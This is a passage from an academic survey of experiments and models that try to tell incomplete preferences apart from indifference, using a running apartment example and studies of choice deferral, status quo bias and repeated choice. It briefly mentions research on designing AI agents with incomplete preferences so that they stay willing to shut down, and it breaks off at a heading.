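Gerasimou's test shows how a person who follows the dominant-choice rule compares two options. She is indifferent if she accepts both from a menu, and undecided if she never accepts either while the other is available. She prefers one if she ever accepts it and turns the other down. The table applies the rule to someone who finds A and B equally good and to someone who cannot rank them. It includes an extra flat at (7,7) that is better than both.

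| Menu | Accepted by the indifferent person | Accepted by the undecided person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, A′ | A, A′ | A, A′ |
| A, B | A, B | None |
| A+, B | A+ | None |
| A, A+, B | A+ | None |
| A, B, (7,7) | (7,7) | (7,7) |

This test detects incomparability that lists of acceptable options can miss, for example when A, A′ and B are the only flats. Under dominant choice, the undecided person accepts both flats from the menu of A and A′ but neither from the menu of A and B, so the analyst can tell indifference from incomparability without adding a third flat to either menu. The test also works if she may name only one flat, because she still names one of the duplicates and declines to choose between A and B.

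The rule's weak point is that it has her take no flat even though she thinks any of them better than nothing. Gerasimou defends this as psychologically realistic, citing evidence that people defer partly to avoid regret and self-blame. But another person who cannot rank A and B might toss a coin and sign, and would then look indifferent. So although declining can be evidence of incomparability, choosing promptly is poor evidence of indifference.

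### Unattractive flats and crowded menus

People also decline when nothing on offer is good enough. In Gerasimou's model, a person has complete preferences and a fixed standard, and takes the best option if it is better than the standard and otherwise declines. Suppose she adds up the two scores and wants a total above 8. She takes A+ over B, but declines when offered only A and B, which total 8 each, so from that menu alone she looks undecided.

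We can find out by offering her each flat by itself. Someone with a standard of 8 still declines A when it is the only flat, because removing other flats from the menu doesn't make A good enough. An undecided person takes A when it is offered alone.

Gerasimou's remaining model covers choice overload. The person has complete preferences but declines any menu whose complexity exceeds her limit, and adding options never makes a menu simpler. If complexity is just the number of options, she is easy to distinguish from the undecided person, who chooses from the menu of A and A+ but not from the menu of A and B. Both menus have two options, so the overloaded person would choose from both or decline both.

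But complexity could instead mean, for example, the time she needs to compare the options. Suppose she finds every menu that mixes quiet flats with light ones too complex. The five flats make 26 menus of two or more. She declines the 21 mixed menus and chooses from the other five menus, exactly as the undecided person does, so choice data from all 26 can't distinguish the two explanations.

Adding the flat at (7,7) separates them. In Gerasimou's model, a person who can handle the menu of x and y and the menu of y and z can also handle the menu of x and z. So someone who takes (7,7) over both A and B must be able to choose between A and B. If she declines that menu, this kind of overload is not the reason.

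### What shoppers do

Psychologists studied deferral before economists modelled it. Tversky and Shafir's *Choice under Conflict* (1992) argued that people are more likely to delay choosing when their options conflict. In one study, people could take a flat or wait to learn about others. More people waited when the researchers added a second flat with a different rent and distance from campus. The addition should not make someone who simply takes the most valuable option more likely to wait, because a second flat does not make the first one worse.

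Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, asked 190 students to imagine shopping for speakers, answering machines, laptops and shavers. On average, 41 per cent declined to buy when they saw one attractive product. This rose to 52 per cent when they also saw a second, about equally attractive product, and fell to 28 per cent when the second product was clearly worse.

Dominant choice predicts both changes. But students were no more likely to defer when the two products differed on four features than when they differed on two. In other problems, adding a product with only minor differences, such as a camera with a slightly different shutter speed, also raised deferral by 11 percentage points. Dhar concluded that people hesitate when options are close in overall attractiveness, regardless of how much they conflict. That makes deferral harder to interpret, because someone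 with a single utility scale who cannot tell which of two similar cameras is slightly better would hesitate too.

Another of Dhar's studies supports incomparability more directly. Before choosing, some students practised trade-offs by stating how many dollars they would pay for a little more of a feature. Deferral fell from about 45 to 30 per cent. When one product was clearly better than the other, practice made no significant difference. One would expect this if students deferred because they lacked an exchange rate between features, though practice could also have helped them notice small differences on a scale they already had.

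In another study, Dhar let some students who were choosing between two cassette tapes take both, and deferral fell by 21 points. So the students probably had not found the tapes unattractive. It doesn't follow that they were indifferent between them, because people usually prefer two tapes to one.

All these choices were hypothetical, and participants lost nothing by waiting. The basic effects may also be unreliable. In *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2022) report 40 replications, with 26,703 participants in total, that cast doubt on the findings of Tversky and Shafir and of Dhar. The older deferral rates can't be used to estimate how common incomplete preferences are. Such preferences could still be common if most people who have them pick something anyway.

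### Paying to keep both options open

In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) had subjects choose between a lottery p and a sure amount of money q, or postpone the choice at a small cost. According to *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022), subjects who committed at once got p\* or q\*, which were p and q with a small amount added to their prizes. Those who postponed chose between the original p and q a week later. Danan and Ziegelmeyer counted a subject as undecided if she preferred postponing over committing to p\* and also over committing to q\*.

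Someone with complete and stable preferences would never do that. If she finds p at least as good as q, then

$$p^{*} \succ p \succeq q$$

and committing to p\* is better than anything she could choose next week. If she finds q at least as good, the same argument favours q\*. The design therefore excludes strict preference as well as indifference. Danan and Ziegelmeyer found enough postponement to conclude that preferences are "significantly incomplete".

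The argument depends on the word "stable". In the earlier case, the person will care only about quiet if she works at home and only about light if she works in an office. If the two are equally likely and she will find out next week which it is, A and B each have an expected value of 4 today (half of 6 plus half of 2). Waiting lets her take A if she works at home and B if she works in an office, which is worth 6 either way. She has complete preferences and is exactly indifferent today, yet she would give up as much as 2 points of value to wait.

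A subject might expect her mood or her need for cash to change within a week, even though the lottery ticket stays the same. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) object that Danan and Ziegelmeyer's conclusion depends on assuming a link between incomplete preferences and a taste for flexibility. Danan states this assumption explicitly in the dissertation cited earlier.

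The link can also fail in the other direction, because an undecided person may dislike having the choice. *Aversion to choice and other choice attitudes*, a doctoral thesis from the Public University of Navarre, argues that incomplete preferences can make a person either like or dislike having a choice, depending on when, if ever, she becomes able to rank her options. Someone torn between two flats has a reason to keep both options open if her employer will soon tell her where she is going to work. If she expects to be just as torn next week, paying to wait would only give her another week of worrying.

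Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2022), in *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences*, experimentally tested the hypothesis that the same person would welcome some choices and avoid others, depending on whether she could compare the options and on when any incomparability was resolved. Subjects' attitudes did vary from one set of options to another and depended on how the subjects ranked the options. *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, a theoretical paper by the same authors, describes people who find a set of options less appealing if it contains even one pair they can't rank. In Danan and Ziegelmeyer's experiment, such a person might commit at once just to be rid of the choice, and would then appear to have complete preferences.

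### Choosing headsets with and without a way out

Costa-Gomes and colleagues compared people who had to choose with people who could defer. In two experiments at the University of St Andrews, subjects saw all 26 possible menus of two or more headsets from a set of five. The headsets had similar prices but were hard to compare. One, for example, was wireless but came from a less familiar brand. Subjects in the forced treatment had to pick one headset from every menu, while those in the free treatment could also answer "I'm not choosing now".

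At the end, the experimenters drew one menu at random for each subject, who then had to choose from it. One subject in four received the headset she chose. If she had deferred on that menu earlier, she paid £1 in the first experiment or 50p in the second. If she had picked a headset and now switched to another, she paid £4 or £6.

The analysis covers 128 subjects in the forced treatment and 154 in the free treatment. In the free treatment, 35 per cent of subjects deferred at least once, and they deferred on about 12 menus each. One of them chose headset v when w and y were the alternatives, chose headset z against the same two, and deferred whenever v and z appeared together.

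| | Forced treatment | Free treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never contradicted an earlier choice | 57% | 71% |
| Average number of choices that break consistency | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Incomplete preferences fit best | 0% | 29% |
| Incomplete preferences fit perfectly | 0% | 10% |

As with the gift cards, the gap in consistency arises partly because people who defer make fewer choices, and so have fewer chances to be inconsistent. To adjust for this, the researchers simulated subjects who chose at random from the menus on which each real subject had made a choice. About 10 per cent of the simulated free-treatment subjects were perfectly consistent, and almost none of the forced ones were. Subtracting these rates from the real ones leaves 61 per cent in the free treatment and 57 per cent in the forced one, which reduces the gap from 14 points to about 4.

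A personality questionnaire gives better evidence that forced choices cause the inconsistency. Among the third of subjects who described themselves as most indecisive, 47 per cent were consistent in the forced treatment and 78 per cent in the free one. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 70 and 72 per cent. Some of the 31-point gap among the indecisive must be mechanical too, since people who deferred had higher indecisiveness scores, but the gap is large. Another experiment, with lotteries instead of headsets, found no significant overall difference in consistency between the treatments.

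Incomplete preferences best fit 29 per cent of subjects, close to the 27 per cent in the free treatment of the gift-card experiment. Among subjects who deferred at least once, the share is above 80 per cent, but here too every deferral counts against the rival model, utility maximisation. A perfect fit is a stricter test, and 30 per cent of the subjects who deferred met it. That figure also needs care, because eight subjects deferred on all or nearly all menus, and anyone who always defers fits dominant choice perfectly, with preferences that rank nothing.

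### Which designs exclude the other explanations

Subjects had no financial reason to defer when they disliked the headsets, because they eventually had to choose from the same menu. Yet in the first experiment, 58 of the 144 otherwise usable free-treatment subjects (about 40 per cent) deferred when only one headset was on offer and there was nothing to compare, whether through dislike, confusion or something else. The authors excluded these subjects but report that their main results hold with them included. The second experiment had no single-headset menus, so it could not identify such people. In *Decide To Defer*, a poster by Su (2023), the average value of the options predicted deferral better than their similarity did, which also suggests that people may defer for reasons other than difficulty comparing options.

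The second headset experiment better rules out the hope of new information as a reason for deferring. In the first, subjects could try the headsets before their final choice, so paying £1 to keep their options open might have been reasonable. In the second, they learned nothing new, yet they deferred about as often. But deferring also cost less in the second experiment and switching cost more, which could have hidden a fall in deferral.

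Subjects deferred about as often on large menus as on pairs, so overload from the number of options is unlikely. The result does not obviously favour incomplete preferences either, since the undecided person in the flats example would decline six of her ten pairs, nine of her ten menus of three, and every larger menu. A constant rate is easier to explain if many subjects had a favourite headset that they chose from the larger menus.

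Participants in both headset experiments may still have deferred because they valued flexibility. In the second, deferring cost 50p and switching cost £6, so deferring was worthwhile for anyone who thought there was more than a one-in-twelve chance that she would later pay to switch. But participants made their final choice after a short time, so a change of mind was less likely than in Danan and Ziegelmeyer's experiment, where a week passed.

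Neither headset experiment rules out the possibility that subjects deferred to avoid the effort of thinking. A subject paid for deferring only if the experimenters drew that menu and she also won a headset. In the second experiment, the expected cost of one deferral was therefore 50p divided by 104, or about half a penny. Someone with complete preferences who found it tiring to work out which headset she liked best could defer on every menu and then think carefully about only the one that counted.

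*The dynamics of deferred decision* (Bhatia and Mullett, 2016) models deferral without any incomparability. In the model, a person gathers evidence about each option until one reaches a threshold, and she defers if none has done so by a deadline. Options of similar value take longer to separate, so they cause more deferral. The model reproduces eight known findings, including Dhar's result about similar options and the lower rate of deferral when one option is better on every feature.

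Duplicate flats, A and A′, might help to tell the explanations apart. Only chance can lead someone to favour one over the other, so a person who defers only because she runs out of time might defer on them too, while the undecided person accepts both. A real person would probably notice that the flats are identical and stop deliberating, so the test needs flats that differ only in ways she does not care about, such as the colour of the front door.

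The evidence from time pressure is less clear. *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral* reports across five studies that time pressure reduces deferral when choices are difficult. If deferral were only unfinished thinking, time pressure should increase it. The paper attributes part of the reduction to simpler decision rules. For example, a hurried person might consider only quiet and take A. Because this is a completion rule, her quick choice would not show that she had ranked the flats.

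| Other reason to defer | Danan and Ziegelmeyer | First headset experiment | Second headset experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escaping unattractive options | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Expecting new information | Partly excluded | Possible | Excluded |
| Expecting to change one's mind | Possible | Less likely | Less likely |
| Saving the effort of thinking | Possible | Possible | Possible |

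Deferral can also measure how far a person's indecision extends. Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, registered a design in which subjects work through lists of choices between lotteries and may defer on some of them. The same method would work with the flats. Keep B at (2,6) and vary the quiet score q of a flat at (q,2). The two flats tie when the weight on quiet is

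$$w = \frac{4}{q+2}$$

A person who finds only weights between 0.45 and 0.55 reasonable takes B when q is below about 5.3, takes the quiet flat when q is above about 6.9, and defers in between. The two ends of that range show which weights she considers reasonable. An indifferent person is tied at only one value of q, and has no reason to pay for a delay even there. Someone who cannot notice small differences on a single scale might also defer over a range, so the experimenter would still need to check whether the pair stays unranked after a noticeable improvement to each flat in turn.

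## Switching and sequences of trades

People often have to choose between keeping what they have and switching to something else. A tenant living in A+ = (7,2) hears that B = (2,6) has come free and must decide whether to move. Next month she may get a different offer. A series of such decisions can leave her in a flat she would never have moved to directly.

Suppose she cannot rank quiet flats against light ones, and agrees to any swap that isn't clearly for the worse. She swaps A+ for B, because she doesn't rank A+ above B. Later she swaps B for A = (6,2), because she doesn't rank B above A. Each swap was reasonable by itself, but after both she has lost a point of quiet and gained nothing. A landlord could then charge her a small fee to move from A back to A+ and repeat the swaps. Someone who finds A and B equally good would refuse the first swap, because she ranks A+ above B.

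Mandler uses such series to define the difference between indifference and incomparability. A series of trades is harmful if the person trading ranks her starting option above her final one. Two options are indifferent if adding a swap between them can never turn a harmless series into a harmful one. They are incomparable if she ranks neither above the other and such a swap can do so. Trading A+ for B is harmless, but adding a swap of B for A makes the series harmful, so A and B are incomparable.

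This agrees with the earlier definition, under which two options are indifferent if the same options are better than each and the same options are worse than each. Whether a series of trades is harmful depends only on its first and last options. If some option z is better than x but not better than y, then trading z for y is harmless, but then trading y for x makes the series harmful. If z is worse than x but not worse than y, then trading y for z is harmless, but first trading x for y makes the series harmful. If there is no such z, substituting x for y, or y for x, at either end of a series doesn't change whether it is harmful.

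If A, A′ and B are the only flats, A and B look indifferent. Under the trading definition, this mistake doesn't matter at first, because no series of trades among the three can harm her. It can start to matter once A+ comes onto the market. An assistant that had recorded A and B as interchangeable would therefore need to check again whenever a new flat appeared.

### A test with three choices

Mandler's definition depends on which options she ranks above others, and an observer has to find that out. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has described a test that needs only three choices, provided the observer already knows that she ranks A+ above A.

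1. She chooses between A and B, and takes A. She therefore does not strictly prefer B.
2. She is now in A and accepts an offer of B in exchange. She therefore does not strictly prefer A.
3. She is now in B and refuses an offer of A+ in exchange. If she were indifferent between A and B, she would have accepted.

The first two choices exclude strict preference and the third excludes indifference, leaving incomparability. This inference requires the observer to know something about her preferences beforehand. Someone who sees only her choices can always find a complete ranking that fits them, for example by supposing that she likes to move exactly once.

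Even with that knowledge, the test doesn't rule out the person in the earlier threshold example, who could make the same three choices. As before, improving the other flat too rules her out. Here, that means offering her B+ = (2,7) in exchange for A.

A change of taste is harder to exclude. Suppose she prefers A at first, then starts working from a gloomy office and comes to care much more about light. She swaps A for B and refuses to give up B for A+. She has a complete ranking at every moment, and she passes the test only because that ranking changes between her first and second choices.

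The test also misses most people whose preferences are incomplete. If such a person accepts any swap between unranked flats with probability p, they accept at the second step and refuse at the third with probability p(1 − p), which is at most one in four. The test misses anyone who always accepts these swaps, because they take A+ at the third step and look indifferent, and anyone who always refuses them, because they stay in A at the second step and never reach the third.

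### Staying put

Bewley described the person who always refuses. Under his inertia assumption, she keeps what she has unless the alternative is better according to every belief in her set (or every utility function, if her tastes conflict). The table compares her with someone who finds A and B equally good and has no attachment to where she lives.

| Lives in | Offered | Undecided, with inertia | Indifferent between A and B |
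| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | A′ | Stays | Either |
| A | B | Stays | Either |
| A | A+ | Moves | Moves |
| A | B+ | Stays | Moves |
| B | A | Stays | Either |
| B | A+ | Stays | Moves |
| B | B+ | Moves | Moves |

Inertia protects her from harmful sequences of trades, since every move she makes is an improvement. But an observer learns very little when she lives in A and refuses B, because she also refuses the duplicate A′, and an indifferent person who finds moving a nuisance would refuse both.

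The informative rows are those where an indifferent person would move but she stays. An observer who can decide where people start should therefore put some in B and offer them A+, and put others in A and offer them B+. Offering A+ to people in A is a useful control. If they accept but people in B refuse A+, the nuisance of moving cannot fully explain the refusals.

Analysts should not fit only Bewley's model to such data, because it allows almost no indifference. Gerasimou's *On the indifference relation in Bewley preferences* shows that, under general conditions, a person in this model cannot be indifferent between two different monetary prospects if her set of beliefs has full dimension (roughly, if her beliefs about the odds vary in every direction). For example, if she thinks the probability of working at home lies anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, two flats are equally good for her only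 if they have equal expected value at both 0.3 and 0.7, which requires them to be equally quiet and equally bright. The model would therefore classify nearly every unexplained refusal as incomparability, whatever the person's actual reason for refusing.

*Rational choice with status quo bias* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2005) proposes a theory in which a person's current situation can affect her choice, with ordinary choice theory as a special case. *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) gives a more general model. In it, a person who starts with nothing picks the option with the highest utility. A person who already has something first discards every option that does not appeal to her given what she has, then picks the one with the highest utility among the rest. In a stricter version, an option appeals to her only if it does at least as well as her current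 one on each of several criteria.

If the criteria are quiet and light, and her utility is the sum of the two scores, the stricter version predicts the same behaviour as Bewley's inertia in every row of the table. It also predicts that, before she has a flat, she chooses A+ over B because A+ totals 9 and B totals 8. Once she lives in B, she refuses A+. If this model were right, an observer could learn her completion rule from the first choice, and learn from the second that she doesn't rank A+ above B.

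### Someone who hates losing things

But a person with a complete ranking can behave the same way. Suppose she goes by the total score but counts anything she loses from her current flat twice, which economists call loss aversion. If she moves from B to A+, she gains 5 points of quiet and loses 4 of light. She values that move at 5 − 8 = −3, so she stays. She also refuses to leave A for B+. If she has no current flat, she chooses A+ over B every time.

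For single offers the match is exact. A loss-averse person accepts a trade that gains g points on one score and loses l on the other only if g is more than 2l. Compare someone who counts losses normally, but regards every weight on quiet from 1/3 to 2/3 as reasonable and moves only if all of them favour it. When the gain is in quiet, she requires

$$wg > (1-w)\,l \quad \text{for every } w \text{ from } 1/3 \text{ to } 2/3$$

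The condition is hardest to meet at w = 1/3, where it becomes g > 2l. When the gain is in light, it is hardest to meet at w = 2/3, where it is also g > 2l. The two people therefore accept and refuse the same offers from any starting flat, so an observer cannot distinguish them using single keep-or-switch decisions, however many there are.

Offering two alternatives at once can help tell the two people apart. Suppose both live in B and can move to (12,2) or (6,6). To the loss-averse person, (12,2) is worth 10 − 8 = 2 and (6,6) is worth 4, so she takes (6,6), although she would have taken (12,2) if she had no flat. The person in Masatlioglu and Ok's model, with the range of weights just described, finds both flats acceptable and takes (12,2) because it has the higher total. Living in B can rule out some flats for her, but it doesn't affect how she ranks the rest.

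Masatlioglu and Ok doubt that people always ignore their current option when choosing what to replace it with. They imagine someone who would leave a job in New York for one in either Boston or San Diego. The New York job may still affect which of the two she takes, because Boston is also on the East Coast. If living in a light flat makes a tenant care more about light, starting people in different flats partly changes the preferences the observer is trying to measure.

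### Dice and bags

Experimenters can also separate the explanations by changing what people know about the odds. Loss aversion and fear of regret could make someone hold on to a gamble whether or not she knows the odds. In Bewley's theory with a single utility function, a person is undecided only if she doesn't know the odds.

Sautua (2017), in *Does uncertainty cause inertia in decision making?*, tested two possible sources of inertia, regret aversion and the indecision caused by unknown odds. Participants received a gamble at random and could swap it for another plus a small bonus. When both gambles had the same known odds, 31 per cent refused to swap, compared with 49 per cent when the odds of both were unknown.

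*Risk, Ambiguity, and Diversification* (Sautua, 2016), a follow-up that first appeared as a working paper, let 100 people at the University of California, Los Angeles pick the original gamble themselves. In one group, each person chose five digits and one of two ten-sided dice, and would win $10 if the die landed on one of those digits. In the other, each person chose a colour, red or blue, and one of two bags, each holding ten balls in an unknown mix of red and blue, and would win $10 if a ball of that colour was drawn. Sautua then offered everyone ten cents to switch to the other die or bag.

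The ten cents serve as the small improvement. Two fair dice are as close to identical as two gambles can be, so anyone without some attachment to the first die should take the money. Yet 47 per cent of people with dice kept theirs, as did 61 per cent of people with bags.

If the dice condition measures inertia without any incomparability, unknown odds account for 14 of the 61 percentage points, or less than a quarter. In the earlier experiment they account for 18 of 49, or more than a third. Neither share is precise. The 14-point gap is only weak evidence by itself (p = 0.078, one-tailed), though a similar gap in both experiments makes it more credible. Most refusals in both experiments need another explanation, and Sautua suggests regret, since losing after a switch may feel worse than losing after staying put.

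The contents of the bags were also less uncertain than they could have been, because an assistant set the number of red balls by drawing a number from 0 to 10 out of a cup while everyone watched. A participant who worked through this would conclude that either bag gave her an even chance. If she held that single belief, Bewley's theory predicts that she would take the ten cents. The theory therefore explains the extra refusals only if people did not average over the possible mixes.

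In the next stage, participants could keep the gamble they had just settled on, or play both dice or both bags for $5 each. Let q be the chance of winning with the original bag and r the chance with the other. The split pays an average of 10 × (q + r)/2 dollars, which is more than the original bag's 10q only if r is greater than q. Someone unsure which bag is better should therefore also be unable to rank the split against her original bag, and should keep the original. But 20 of the 30 people who had refused ten cents to change bags moved to the split, as did 13 of the 24 who had kept their die. They left the status quo for a hedge that was not better under every belief, which Bewley's inertia assumption rules out. Sautua reports that no major theory of choice under uncertainty predicts this pattern.

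In the last stage, people with bags said what they would do after seeing one practice draw from each bag, and people with dice said what they would do if the odds changed. Sautua compared responses to draws that favoured one bag with responses to odds of 60 to 40 on the dice. Seventy-six per cent of people with bags repeated their previous choice whichever bag the draws favoured, while 35 per cent of people with dice did so whichever die had the better odds. Given how the assistant filled the bags, one winning draw should raise a bag's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent, and one losing draw should lower it to 30. People therefore responded much less to the draws than to the dice odds, although the draws were at least as strong as evidence. Either wide sets of beliefs or a poor understanding of how much one draw reveals could explain this.

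Comparing the two experiments also reveals a weakness in the three-choice test. People who had picked their own gamble refused to switch more often than people who had received one at random, by 16 points with known odds and 12 with unknown odds (the second difference is only marginally significant). Those who picked had chosen the die or bag before hearing that it would be their ticket in a lottery. By the last step of the three-choice test, a person is living in a flat she has just agreed to move to, so her refusal of A+ may partly reflect that agreement.

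### When owning something matters

Refusal rates alone cannot show what people would have chosen if they had owned neither good. Masatlioglu and Ok cite an experiment by Jack Knetsch in which about half the participants chose the first of two goods when they owned neither, while about 90 per cent kept it when they already had it. Undecided people who stick with what they have would behave like this, but so would loss-averse people and indifferent people who couldn't be bothered to trade.

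Maltz and Romagnoli (2015), in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, measured the same people's choices before and after giving them one of the options. They asked 143 students at New York University to choose 15 times between a gamble paying $10 or $4 and various alternatives. They then gave each student that gamble and repeated the 15 questions as offers to switch. The four versions of the experiment differed in whether the students knew the odds.

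| Odds of the owned gamble | Odds of the alternative | Rise in choosing the first gamble once owned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Known | 4 points (not significant) |
| Known | Unknown | 12 points |
| Unknown | Known | 10 points |
| Unknown | Unknown | 1 point (not significant) |

Loss aversion predicts a rise in every row. Bewley's theory correctly predicts none in the first row and allows for one in the next two, but it fails in the last. Maltz and Romagnoli show that if the set of beliefs is symmetric, someone who sticks with a gamble with known odds when the alternative's odds are unknown should also stick with their current gamble when the odds of both are unknown. The model in *A Canonical Model* can accommodate all four results, but Maltz and Romagnoli point out that it could also have accommodated the opposite results.

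They suggest that people struggle to compare options of different kinds, so they keep what they have. That would fit the flats example, where A and A+ are both quiet and B is a different kind of flat. But they formed this conjecture after seeing the data, and they leave testing it to later work.

Sautua found more inertia when both gambles had unknown odds, the case where Maltz and Romagnoli found almost none. Differences in design may explain some of this disagreement. Sautua offered a bonus worth 1 per cent of the prize, so a slight attachment was enough to make someone refuse to switch. Maltz and Romagnoli's alternatives improved in steps of 50 cents, about 7 per cent of the value of a typical gamble, so a slight attachment would change an answer only when a student was already close to a tie. Where they did find an effect, students wanted an extra 5 or 6 per cent before they would switch.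 A test that offers a smaller improvement than that risks measuring the ordinary effect of ownership.

Apparent attachment can also be a preference for doing nothing. Dean (2022), in *Where Do Reference Points Come From?*, separates what a person currently has from what she gets if she does not act, and cites an experiment by Ritov and Baron that found only a preference for inaction. For a tenant who is offered another flat, the two are the same, because she keeps her current flat by ignoring the offer. An experimenter could separate them by having the lease end unless she signs to renew it, so that doing nothing moves her to the other flat. Someone with Bewley's inertia would sign to keep her current flat.

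### Remembering earlier trades

A person who remembers her earlier options can avoid harmful sequences of trades without refusing every trade. Suppose she never takes a flat that is worse than one she has already given up or turned down. She may still swap A+ for B, but she then refuses to swap B for A, because A is worse than A+. An observer could explain both choices by a complete ranking with B first, A+ second and A third.

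Thornley has proposed designing AI agents with incomplete preferences so that they stay willing to shut down. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* derives conditions under which such an agent stays willing and also avoids sequences of actions that foreseeably leave it worse off. If an agent or a person avoids such sequences, waiting for a harmful series of trades is a poor way to detect incomparability.

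The three-choice test still works with this kind of memory, because taking A, swapping it for B and refusing A+ leaves the person with B, which is not worse than anything she passed up. An observer can also compare her answers to the same offer after different histories. If she sometimes accepts A when she started with B, but always refuses it when she swapped A+ for B, her past is affecting her choice in a way that complete and stable preferences do not explain.

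Her memory does interfere with one check on whether her tastes changed during the test, which is to offer her A again at the end. If she accepted, she could not strictly prefer B. But she has just turned down A+, so under her rule she would refuse A whether or not her tastes had changed. An observer would have to repeat the comparison at a time when she starts afresh.

Planning ahead can hide more evidence of incomplete preferences than memory does. *Why Not Subagents?* treats an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. In the flats example, one member cares only about quiet and the other only about light. Between them they veto trading A for B and B for A+, so they never get from A to A+, which would suit them both. The post argues that they should agree in advance to let some of these trades through, at random if necessary.

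Suppose the person is equally likely to start in A or B and will get at most one offer. If she starts in A, she is sure to be offered B, and if she starts in B, she has an even chance of being offered A+. If she refuses all unranked swaps, she is equally likely to end in A or B. Suppose she instead commits to accepting any offer of A+ and tossing a coin to decide whether to accept B. Her chance of ending in B is still one half, because she is as likely to leave it as to arrive. But her chance of ending in A falls to a quarter, and she gains a quarter chance of A+, so the plan is an improvement by her own incomplete preferences.

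To carry it out, she has to know roughly which offers are coming and how often, and keep to the plan when they arrive. The post concedes that its committee ignores the future while trading but plans for it when making the agreement, and that members who expect different offers might not reach an agreement. A tenant dealing with a letting agent seldom knows which offers to expect or how often. If she did, she would take B for A half the time and A+ for B every time, just as she might if she found A and B equally good.

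## Randomising and changing one's answer

Suppose an experimenter asks the person to choose between A+ = (7,2) and B = (2,6) on ten separate days, and she takes A+ six times and B four times. Or suppose the experimenter asks once but lets her leave the choice to a coin, and she does. Both look like signs that she can't rank the pair, but she may change her answer without meaning to, whereas she has to ask for the coin.

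Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, reports that in a 2017 experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, 71 per cent of subjects changed their answer to the same question when the repeats came one after another, and 90 per cent did so when the repeats were further apart. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, describe two common explanations, that a person's preferences vary randomly or that they are stable but she makes mistakes. *Deliberately Stochastic* develops a third, that she varies her answers on purpose. If only one of ten repeats will count, choosing A+ in five and B in the other five is like tossing a coin between them.

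### What frequencies can show

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, work out what a record of repeated choices should look like if its variation comes only from indifference, and what it should look like if some comes from indecisiveness. Write P(x, S) for the share of occasions on which she takes x from menu S. In both cases, she strictly prefers x to y exactly when she always takes it:

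$$x \succ y \iff P(x,\{x,y\}) = 1$$

If indifference is the only source of variation, every other pair is a tie. The record then has to meet two conditions:

- If she sometimes takes x from a menu, she sometimes takes it from every smaller menu that contains it.
- If she sometimes takes x over y, and sometimes takes y from a larger menu that also contains x, she sometimes takes x from that larger menu.

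The undecided person breaks the second condition on the menu of A = (6,2), A+ and B, just as she broke the weak axiom there. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore weaken the condition as Eliaz and Ok weakened the axiom. Under the weaker condition, if she sometimes takes x over *every* option that she sometimes takes from the larger menu, she must sometimes take x from that menu too.

For a person who meets the first condition and the weaker version of the second, Ok and Tserenjigmid count x and y as indifferent if she varies between them and, for every other option z,

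$$P(x,\{x,z\}) = 1 \iff P(y,\{y,z\}) = 1$$

and the same holds with 0 in place of 1. If she varies between x and y but some z breaks this pattern, she is indecisive. This is Eliaz and Ok's definition restated in frequencies, and A+ again separates A from B.

These criteria depend only on whether she takes an option always, sometimes or never, not on how often she takes it. Someone who takes x over y 99 times in 100 counts as indifferent, although an occasional slip is a more likely explanation. If she slips now and then on every menu, she counts as indifferent among all the options. So does anyone who follows the Bradley–Terry model, which gives even a terrible option some chance of being chosen. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore present their conditions as necessary but not sufficient.

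It is also hard to establish that she never takes B over A+. If she takes B one time in ten, she has a 59 per cent chance of not taking it in any of five repeats, and she will then look as if she prefers A+.

Even if we know the choice frequencies exactly, we can mistake noise for incomparability. Take the single scale from the threshold example, with A at 8, B at 8.6 and A+ at 9.2, and suppose that each time she looks at a flat she misjudges it by up to 0.5, up or down. She always takes A+ over A, but sometimes takes A over B and sometimes takes B over A+, so she counts as indecisive between A and B under the criteria. If all errors in that range are equally likely, she takes B over A 92 per cent of the time, which strongly suggests a ranking, but the criteria ignore this. Improving both flats helps here too. If she always takes B+ = (2,7) over B, then B+ must be at least 1 above B on her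 scale, so she will also always take B+ over A.

Ok and Tserenjigmid also consider a person who has a favourite but occasionally tries something else. Her most frequent choice from each menu should be the best option there, and she should choose worse options less often. An undecided person who tosses fair coins does not fit this description. She takes A and B equally often, and A+ and B equally often, which would imply that all three flats are equally good, yet she never takes A over A+. But if she instead takes B six times in ten against either quiet flat, she fits the description, with B as her supposed favourite.

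### Can indifference explain the changes?

In 1959, Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak warned that anyone who treats every changed answer as a sign of indifference would probably find indifference everywhere. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, a 2025 discussion paper from Bonn, Dohmen and Gerasimou tested how much of the variation in people's answers indifference can explain. They had 308 people in Britain and Germany choose among lotteries in 15 menus, each shown five times without feedback. Subjects could also decline to choose, at a small expected cost.

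About a quarter of the subjects made all 75 decisions in a way that fits one complete ranking, with ties allowed. Roughly half of them had at least one tie, and the rest must have given the same answer every time because their rankings had no ties. Indifference alone therefore explains the changed answers of about one subject in eight.

That leaves most subjects unexplained, but their preferences were not necessarily incomplete. By the last round, 57.5 per cent of subjects chose in line with a complete ranking without ties, nearly twice as many as in the first round. Many early changes probably came from people still working out what they wanted. Subjects rarely declined to choose, and did so mainly on the harder menus. An analyst who pools early and late answers could easily mistake this learning for indifference or incomparability.

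### Who would ask for a coin?

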